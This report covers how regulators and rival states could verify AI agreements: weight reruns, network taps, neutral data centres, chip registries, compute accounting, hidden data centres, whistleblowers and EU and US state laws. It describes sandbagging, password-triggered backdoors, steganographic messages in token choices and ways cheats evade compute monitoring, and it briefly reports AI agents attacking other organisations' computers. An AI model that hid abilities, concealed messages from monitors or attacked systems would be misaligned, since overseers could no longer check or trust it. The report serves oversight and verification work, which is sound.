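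The most direct check is to run the public service in enclaves too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that attestation could then show that the weights in use are the same as those tested. This works only if every machine that serves customers has the necessary hardware and the feature stays switched on.

Alternatively, a verifier with access to the committed weights can take a prompt and the answer a user received, run both through the model, and check whether the model would have produced that answer. Processing a finished answer is several times more efficient than generating one, because the chips can handle all the tokens in parallel.

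Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the declared model could have produced many different answers. Karvonen and colleagues rule out most of them by having the provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines the random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then matched exactly, and the differences from rounding were small. The verifier adds up how far the answers depart from what the declared model should have produced and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

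Tests of the method used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. One of the simulated cheats was to store the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and usually a little worse. The method distinguished this version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or after two if the provider also sent a compressed record of the model's internal signals. But when the unaltered model ran on several types of chip, natural variation hid the smallest changes to the largest model, such as a slight increase in randomness. Using the same chips and software for the check as for the service solved this.

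The compressed records have a weakness of their own. A dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it afterwards and send a valid record. A seller trying to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive model, but a developer hiding an unsafe model might accept the expense.

Karvonen and colleagues considered exact matches rarely achievable in practice. Cankaya found that they are achievable if the provider keeps better records. On Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, weights, division of work among the chips and number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, and providers can avoid those routines. Of these details, only the number of requests processed together changes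 often while a service is running, so the provider mainly has to add that number to its logs each time the model runs.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya built a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced the chips' intermediate results exactly.

Exact matching replaces a statistical judgement with a pass or fail result, which makes cheating much harder. It would reveal almost any retraining that changed the weights, even if the new model gave the same answers to ordinary questions. It could also detect a provider secretly processing extra requests alongside the declared ones, because the number of requests processed together affects the rounding. Newer software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives the same result regardless of that number. This is convenient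 for engineers but would remove the clue, and Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves it.

Checking would be affordable. Cankaya's figures imply that, for a large model and answers of typical length, about 30 server processors could check 3,200 answers every day. That would give about a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsified one record in 1,000. The results cover only answers from finished models running on Nvidia hardware. Training uses more of the unpredictable routines, although developers have replacements for them.

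All of these methods require the model's weights, so for a closed model, an auditor or an enclave would have to do the checking for the customer. Customers of open models can already check their providers themselves, and Karvonen and colleagues checked several services that offered a small Llama model.

A match covers only the weights, not the instructions and filters used with them. If the agreed test included the filters, the verifier has to check those too. The verifier also needs a reliable record of the answers, because a developer that chose which ones to report could leave out all those the other model produced.

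### Whose signature to accept

Each of these checks has a root of trust, a component or organisation that must be trustworthy for the result to mean anything. For an attestation, this includes the company that made the chip and vouches for its signing keys.

A customer can probably accept that. To deceive the customer, the developer would have to break the chip's security or persuade the chip maker to risk its whole business for one client. A domestic regulator may also have legal power over both companies.

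A rival state has good reason to reject the chip maker's signed reports, because the prover may control that company. China would have to rely on Nvidia, an American company, to confirm that the United States was keeping its word, and the United States would have to rely on Huawei's reports about Chinese chips. Either government might order its company to sign false reports or build a hidden weakness into its chips.

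The rival cannot settle the question by examining the chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip. Techniques that might do it would destroy the chip, so inspectors could use them only on a sample. New security features designed for an agreement would face the same suspicion. They might also need the active help of Nvidia and Huawei, and chips with these features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI computing power.

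### Watching the cables instead

Off-chip devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap sits on the cables between AI chips, or between a group of chips and the outside world, and records either the data that passes or a fingerprint that doesn't reveal it. If the developer later opens its records, the verifier can check that they match what went through the cable, then rerun some of the work to see whether it produces the same data. As long as every cable has a tap, the developer can no longer choose which answers to report.

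A tap doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two states could plausibly build one together in an older factory, or each take some apart to check for tampering. They could also add taps to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores such a design for cases where the two sides have no processor they both trust. The design aims to show that a group of chips did no undeclared work, but it would not establish whether the declared work obeyed the rules.

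Estimates of the time needed differ. Harack and colleagues think teams could design, build and deploy off-chip devices in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They expect engineers could design and test one version of it in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that such devices still need research before they could resist determined adversaries, although versions based on commercial security features could come sooner.

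The shorter estimate probably applies to a simple device, not to a system that a rival state would rely on. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the difficulty, cost and time of using taps at scale are still largely unknown. Baker and colleagues point out that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips, and that nobody yet knows how to establish from the traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared work.

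Even a perfect tap can miss a message hidden in ordinary-looking data. When several tokens would be equally acceptable at some point in an answer, a cheat can encode secret information in the choice, a technique called steganography. Exact reruns would expose most such messages, because only one token would be correct at each point. Verifiers therefore need both the tap, to check that the records are complete, and the rerun, to check that they contain nothing extra.

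### A data centre that belongs to neither side

The rerun needs a computer that can hold one state's secret model weights while running a test written by the other. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre, which the states would build, maintain and guard together. Neither state could see the data inside.

The prover would do its work in its own data centre, where enclaves or network taps would produce the commitments. It would later send the encrypted files to the neutral centre. A program there would check them against the commitments, rerun the work or apply the agreed test, and release only the result. Harack and colleagues suggest using enclaves and taps in parallel, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

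The neutral centre would also have to get its chips from some manufacturer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, suggests repeating each calculation on several different kinds of trusted computer. If a Chinese-made machine and an American-made one both produced a passing result for the model, that result could be false only if both machines were wrong in the same way.

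Rerunning the work on more machines makes the result more reliable but the weights harder to keep secret, because a single dishonest machine is enough to leak them. The working paper therefore also proposes cutting the machines off from all outside networks, watching them physically and wiping their memory. It separates the powerful computers that rerun the work from much simpler devices that hash the data, compare the results and control what data may leave. Each side would have to trust only the simple devices completely, and those are easier to inspect. A summary of the working paper describes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to replace the isolated machines.

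No government has built such a centre. Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one among the main research needs, along with ways to inspect data-centre hardware and monitor it for tampering. They estimate that states could not verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Getting there depends on political support as well as engineering. The centre would also be an extremely valuable target, because a spy who broke into it might obtain the best models of both countries.

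### A model that behaves differently in tests

Even if these checks establish that the weights are the committed ones, the program ran correctly, the score is genuine and customers are using the same model, the model could still be dangerous if it behaved differently during the test.

A developer could train a model to underperform deliberately on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might build in a backdoor, so that the model answered weapons questions badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. The weights would pass every check in the pipeline because they would be the real weights, and the low score would accurately record what the model did. A model might also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, for example because test questions are tidier than real users' requests.

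To catch a model that hides abilities during tests, the verifier could fine-tune a copy of it inside the protected computer to bring those abilities out. If the verifier has verified the training data, it could search for examples that train the model to fail tests. It could also grade the answers the model gives customers in the deployed service, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Grading these answers would work well for common behaviour but poorly for weapons questions, because hardly any customers ask them. Customers may also object to a foreign government's program reading their conversations.

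None of these methods guarantees that a dangerous ability is absent. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security and authenticity problems. This affects a domestic regulator as much as a rival state, but the regulator can question the people who trained the model, and a domestic developer may have less reason to build in a secret password than a government preparing to break a treaty.

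### A test that steals secrets

Keeping test questions secret protects the verifier, but a government that runs a rival's secret test on its best model has to worry that the test might do more than evaluate the model.

A dishonest test could encode part of the model's weights in the score, but the limit on what leaves the computer makes stealing the whole model this way much harder. A whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through scores alone would take about 800 billion tests. Smaller secrets are much easier to steal. A few scores could reveal the settings of a valuable training method. A rival could also include questions about a classified weapon and learn from the score whether the military had trained the model on secret documents.

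Harack and colleagues recommend opening the testing system to both sides but keeping the content of the tests secret. The host could then inspect the program, confirm that it only gives the model questions and counts correct answers, and let only the total leave. This would stop the program from copying weights, but the host still could not see whether the questions were fair.

For that, they want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would check that a secret test measures what its owner says and nothing else. They accept that such checks may never be perfect. The verifier could also commit to its questions before the test and reveal them once it had stopped using them. The host would then find out whether the rival had been spying, but only after the rival had learned the answers. Questions that contained real weapons knowledge would have to stay secret even then.

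## Looking for undeclared training runs and data centres

A developer could pass every check on its declared model while training a second one in another building. To verify that the developer did no other training runs, a verifier needs an inventory of every chip the developer could have used and an account of what those chips did. Otherwise, an undeclared run could have happened on chips missing from the inventory, or on listed chips whose work was not accounted for.

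### Accounting for known chips

Nvidia's H100 chip is commonly used as a unit for compute accounting. It performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when it runs at roughly 40% of its peak. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, but a million chips would take less than three days.

Suppose a verifier knows of a million such chips and can account for 99% of their computation. The other 1% is equivalent to the work of 10,000 chips, which could reach the limit in about 290 days. If the verifier can account for only 95%, the rest is equivalent to the work of 50,000 chips, which could reach it in about 58 days. With a larger fleet, the same percentages would leave more computation unexplained, and the limit could be reached sooner.

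| Share of chip time unexplained | Time to reach 10^26 operations, fleet of 1 million | Time to reach 10^26 operations, fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 8 years | About 290 days |
| 1% | About 290 days | About 29 days |
| 5% | About 58 days | About 6 days |

The verifier has to add up unexplained chip time across months, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training when it next has spare chips. In a year, a million H100s could complete about 126 training runs of 10^26 operations each. To rule out even one forbidden run of that size, the verifier has to account for more than 99.2% of the chips' time.

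Some unexplained chip time has innocent causes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Chips also sit idle while they wait for repairs or customers. The owner doesn't have to account for every minute, only to show, as Scher and Thiergart put it, that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

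It is harder to work out how many chip-hours a declared job needed. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their peak, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. If a developer tells the verifier that its chips ran at 40% of peak when they ran at 50%, the declared work took only four-fifths of the claimed time, leaving a fifth of the chip time free for something else. In a fleet of a million H100s, that free time would be enough for a forbidden training run in about two weeks.

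If the verifier assumed that every developer reached 50% efficiency, an honest developer at 40% would be unable to account for a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such developers become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, but they recognise that this would transfer technology to a rival.

### What power and network measurements add

Electricity meters can at least show whether chips are working. According to Teague and colleagues, 100,000 H100s and their servers and networking draw about 150 megawatts (MW). A meter that was wrong by 1% could miss 1.5 MW, enough to run about 1,000 chips. Those chips would need almost eight years to reach the limit, so ordinary metering errors are not the main problem, as long as inspectors can rule out hidden cables and generators.

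The main problem is estimating the number of operations from electricity use. A chip's power use depends on the precision of its arithmetic, how often it fetches data from memory, its clock speed and its cooling. Meta noticed that its training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training software also repeats some calculations to avoid storing the results. These repeats use power without adding anything to the model, so a developer could disguise hidden work as repeats. A verifier could limit the repeats it accepts, but this would make honest developers' training less efficient.

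Baker and colleagues describe a subtler way to hide computing work. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B in an hour, and a second server can do either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The developer gives each server the job it does best and gets 200 units of each. It then claims that it gave each server the other job and shows the verifier 100 units of each as proof. The other 100 units of each stay hidden. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting claimed assignments that are inefficient.

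Patterns over time provide more information than totals. Chips that train a model together compute and exchange results in a regular rhythm, which can show up in their power use and network traffic. If a developer says 10,000 chips were answering separate customers' questions, but the chips were constantly exchanging large amounts of data, the verifier has reason to investigate. Network taps could record the traffic itself. A developer might still compress its work into fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test how feasible that is.

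They give no overall error rate for these sensors and expect significant uncertainty even when the sensors perform at their best. They therefore recommend the approach where a relatively small fraction of undeclared computing would not matter much. In the million-chip example, a verifier who also reran samples of the declared work might tolerate a 1% error, but a 5% error would leave room for six forbidden runs a year. Smaller errors probably require a sensor on every chip instead of one for each rack of servers, which could mean making and installing millions of sensors.

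### What a regulator and a rival state can find out

A national regulator can check a developer's account against other organisations' records, but a rival state has to get much of that information remotely or by agreement.

| Evidence | National regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchase records, cloud providers' customer accounts | A shared chip registry, location checks, customs data |
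| Electricity | Bills and meter readings | Estimates from outside; sensors if the agreement allows them |
| Money | Company accounts and bank records | Intelligence on payments |
| Buildings | Searches | Satellite images; inspections the host has agreed to |
| People | Testimony, protected whistleblowers | Agents and defectors; interviews the host has agreed to |

The regulator could start by looking for large payments. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, the chips alone would cost about $210 million, and a developer would struggle to keep a payment of that size out of its accounts. The developer could split the rental among several cloud providers under different names. Each provider would see only an ordinary customer, but a regulator with all their records could add up the usage across those customers.

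Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers sell to each customer. They rate the likely effectiveness as medium and note that nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. They give a low rating to checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business. That check might still catch clumsy lies, such as an AI company's claim, in an example from Baker and colleagues, that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

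A regulator's legal powers largely end at its country's border. If a developer rents chips in a country that won't share records, the regulator has to rely on some of the same methods a rival state would use.

Published models provide some indirect evidence about undeclared training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If they all match, no published model came from a secret run. But this check would not detect a secret model that a developer kept for its own research or a government kept for its army.

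### Following chips from the factory

Verifiers could search for secret data centres or try to track every chip. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying more on tracking chips. Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier can monitor production, and a chip stays on the verifier's list wherever its owner installs it. A list of data centres is less useful if developers can spread one training run over many small sites.

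A registry would record the owner and location of each chip from manufacture to destruction. The verifier could then compare the number of chips made with the number it can locate. Suppose factories have made 5 million chips and the verifier can account for 4.9 million. The missing 100,000 chips, 2% of the total, could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Older chips are hard to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and a new registry would have to find chips like these after years of resale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and server makers sell some chips directly and others through a few large distributors, who usually supply many small resellers around the world. Export records show how many chips the US has shipped to a buyer over the years, but not how many the buyer still has.

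Inspectors who visit a buyer also need to confirm that the equipment is genuine. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check credentials and test that the equipment works. Since a serial number can be a sticker, they consider it stronger evidence if the chip is switched on and proves its identity with its secret key.

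They also propose asking owners to send in chips picked at random. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which is too little time to retrieve it easily from another country. If 1% of the chips had disappeared, about 300 requests would probably reveal it. The requests would add little to normal maintenance, since operators already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

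This works for an exporter that can refuse further sales. A state that makes its own chips does not depend on an exporter, so its rival would need an agreement that also covered the chip factories.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. The true distance is usually much shorter, since signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre and cables seldom run straight. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

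A chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying its reply to a server, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to travel from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back. For this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes signal delay as harder to fake than an internet address or a satellite position that the device reports.

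Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and other fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one who assumes only that signals can't travel faster than light. However, the second method leaves a larger area where the chip could be, which may include both sides of a border. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want many servers close to the places where smuggling is most likely.

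A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a computer next to the server and use the real chip anywhere. Someone who took over the server could falsify the measurements directly. The method also can't track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be switched on and connected. A smuggled chip might never go online, so the rules would have to require owners to explain why a chip doesn't respond.

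The technology is cheap compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on a study by Brass and Aarne, put the cost at under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws on the same study but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia describes the software as opt-in, so a smuggler could presumably just not use it.

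The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. It would also require chip makers to report possible smuggling and the Department of Commerce to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Eight House members introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Bill Huizenga's office, in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, gave the result as 42–0.

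Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues in reply, in *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch. This addresses the fear that the government will demand such a mechanism, but does not ban it.

By mid-July 2026, Senate leaders were planning to add the bill to the annual defence policy act, though much about that act remained unsettled, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), on Senator Banks's website.

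Even if Congress passes the act, a rival state will learn nothing from it about chips inside the United States, because it covers only exports. For an international agreement, each side would probably want its own servers near the other's data centres and a reason to trust the keys in chips that the other side's companies made.

### Finding hidden data centres

If chips are missing from the registry, the verifier can look for the building that holds them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's permission. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment and measure heat. Customs data may show that a country imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, and bank records may show who paid for them. Estimates of electricity use could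 show that a supposed warehouse uses as much power as a data centre.

A state can prepare for each of these. It could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal. It could buy through shell companies, or use older chips and chips made domestically, which never cross a border.

It could also work more slowly. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year and would draw only about 12 MW. Satellite analysts might overlook the smaller site because many industrial sites use as much power, even if they could easily recognise a site with 100,000 chips.

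Teague and colleagues studied whether a cluster of 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed at a depth of about 35 metres. Most coastal currents would disperse its heat so well that the surface temperature would change by less than it varies naturally. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to detect it, usually inside the other state's territorial waters. Even then, they would mostly pick up transformer hum, which ships and wind farms also produce.

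Building the underwater cluster would be much harder to hide. The cluster would need dozens of pressure-resistant containers and a heavy power cable, and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay such cables. Repairs would also be difficult. Llama 3's training stopped about once every three hours, and engineers often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a connector, which they can't easily do under water. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would find it easier to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

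Their findings suggest that verifiers should watch construction closely. A site finished before the agreement began might leave few signs afterwards, and long negotiations would give a state time to build one. An agreement could therefore call for records of past construction and chip purchases. For new sites, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms.

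Intelligence agencies may do better than satellites, because they can also recruit informants and intercept messages. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe its claim. It may be more practical to use a secret tip to choose which site to inspect.

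### Whistleblowers

A large secret project needs engineers, builders, suppliers and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably omit many people who could notice an undeclared run, such as the staff who maintain the data centre.

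Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87%. If the developer tells only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if all 200 know but fear of punishment reduces each person's chance to 0.1%. In reality the chances are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but the example shows why secrecy and intimidation both make a report less likely.

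Legal protection makes people more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and the law protects them from retaliation. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A similar reward for exposing a forbidden training run could exceed an engineer's lifetime earnings.

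Such cases show that insiders will report serious wrongdoing in exchange for money and protection. But a verifier needs to know what share of violations goes unreported, and the cases don't show that. Large rewards may also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the report independently.

Many employees won't know that anything is wrong. A technician may maintain 20,000 chips without knowing that the company has declared only 10,000. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to see the declarations that concern their own work. Employees could read them on a supervised computer whose screen is hidden from both the employer's and the verifier's representatives, so that the verifier learns no secrets from it and the employer can't tell which line made an employee hesitate.

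A regulator can punish a company that fires a whistleblower and use its legal powers to investigate the report before anyone removes the evidence. An engineer who reports a hidden training run to the regulator might lose friends and future job offers, but would have the state's protection.

### When the state is the one cheating

A government that treats whistleblowing as treason will probably also try to block whistleblowers' reports. Encrypted messages offer limited help, because the government might have put a camera in an engineer's office or tampered with their computer. Baker and colleagues instead propose an agreement that requires each state to send relevant employees regularly to face-to-face meetings in a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give a whistleblower away.

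The state might send impostors to the interviews or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check interviewees' identities against published papers and social media, and ask questions that only someone in the job could answer. It couldn't interview everyone, since the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. It would have to concentrate on people likely to notice a violation, and the state would know who those people were.

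Anonymity also protects whistleblowers less when few people know the secret. If only eight engineers worked on a hidden training run and inspectors arrived at the site a week after the engineers had visited it, the government would have eight suspects. Baker and colleagues mention offering whistleblowers asylum, but a government could still punish relatives who stayed behind.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody means to report one. The verifier might ask two engineers separately what a group of chips was doing in March and compare their answers. A false story has to fit the power readings, the chip records and the other employees' accounts, so it becomes harder to maintain as more people have to tell it. But a state can coach a small team, and it will insist on limiting the questions to protect its legitimate secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable,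 but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, citing their strong record elsewhere. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, given what a small, loyal team could hide. The more cautious view seems right for rival states, because an engineer in a secret state project would not have the support of a regulator and courts, as the Merrill Lynch whistleblowers did.

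Even so, these methods would be useful early in an agreement, because they need no new technology and can begin while engineers are still developing sensors. They would also make it riskier to falsify sensor data. To falsify its power readings, for example, a state would need people to alter the meters, and any of them could reveal it. This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people need to know about a run, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

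### Training in many places, with less compute

Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites. If a developer divided the 30,000 chips of a three-month run among 20 sites, the chips at each site would draw only about 2.3 MW, roughly as much as the first phase of a partly submerged data centre that opened near Shanghai in 2026. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that broke a ban on large runs to use highly distributed training, so they think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres.

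Splitting a training run across many sites mainly affects the search for buildings. The run still needs 10^26 operations, so a complete chip registry would show the same 30,000 chips missing whether they were in one place or 20. More sites also need more staff and suppliers, who might talk. The threat to compute accounting is greater if the developer takes a little unexplained time from each of many declared sites. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained time across all of them, even if the amount at each site is too small to matter alone.

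More efficient algorithms are a more serious problem. Suppose the compute required for a particular dangerous ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could train a model with that ability using 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The 10,000 unexplained chips in the million-chip fleet could then train it in 36 days instead of 290. To keep the original warning time, the verifier would have to reduce the unexplained share from 1% to about 0.13%, and power sensors are probably not precise enough for that.

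The developer can also start from a model it already has. If adding a dangerous skill to a declared model took 10^23 operations, those same 10,000 chips could do it in about seven hours. Running a finished model takes even fewer chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful model might be dangerous even without large-scale deployment, and that power sensors and staff reports would probably miss a small deployment. They think network taps or security features on the chips might help by showing that the weights had never left the machines where they belonged.

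Baker and colleagues still favour checks based on compute. They argue that the most advanced models continue to require thousands of chips, and that efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 have not changed the broad trend. Other inputs are harder to track because electricity has many other uses and a stolen algorithm or dataset takes up almost no space. A compute limit also does not affect most small companies and researchers, whereas a limit on small models might require inspecting ordinary people's computers.

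Baker and colleagues do not expect a fixed limit to last. Chips will become faster and more numerous and algorithms will improve, so it is probably not viable to keep everyone from reaching a particular capability indefinitely. Verifiers could instead monitor the most advanced systems, giving governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed longer, they could slow the growth in compute by restricting the manufacture and purchase of chips. They might also restrict expensive experiments on new algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe this as a costly option.

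## How national rules and auditors check AI companies

A regulator looking for an undeclared training run could use purchase records, cloud accounts and sworn testimony, but only if the law lets it demand them. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. Each law starts with the developer's report on itself. The laws differ mainly in who checks that report, and some require no check unless something goes wrong.

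### From filing to fine in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure for checking AI companies. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must first document their models for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents and loss of control. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests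 Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

The developer in the running example would describe its weapons test in these documents. It would also have to notify the Commission of a large training run, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced. This threshold is a tenth of the limit in the no-other-run claim. But the Commission relies on the developer to count the operations and report the run, and the Act does not require anyone to account for all their chips.

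The next step is a request for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require the documents it needs to check compliance.

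If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. Refusing this access is punishable. The AI Office could therefore rerun the weapons test if it had somewhere safe to do so. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

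Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. By the rule given earlier for deterring a cheat, if breaking the law were worth €100 million to the developer, a chance of detection above 25% would deter it. If breaking the law were worth €1 billion, the chance would have to exceed 77%. Being shut out of the European market would cost the developer much more than the fine.

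These figures apply only if the Commission is willing to impose the maximum. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, since the first months would probably show companies what to expect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Publicly, at least, enforcement had not gone far beyond requests for information.

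### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A customer could learn something about the weapons test from these disclosures, but the law does not require anyone to repeat the test.

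SB 53 also requires developers to report only serious incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend this requirement to loss-of-control incidents, after AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' computers.

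California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A developer that stood to gain $100 million from an early release and risked only one such fine would have to expect a 99% chance of detection before honesty became more profitable. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the loss, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company of this size.

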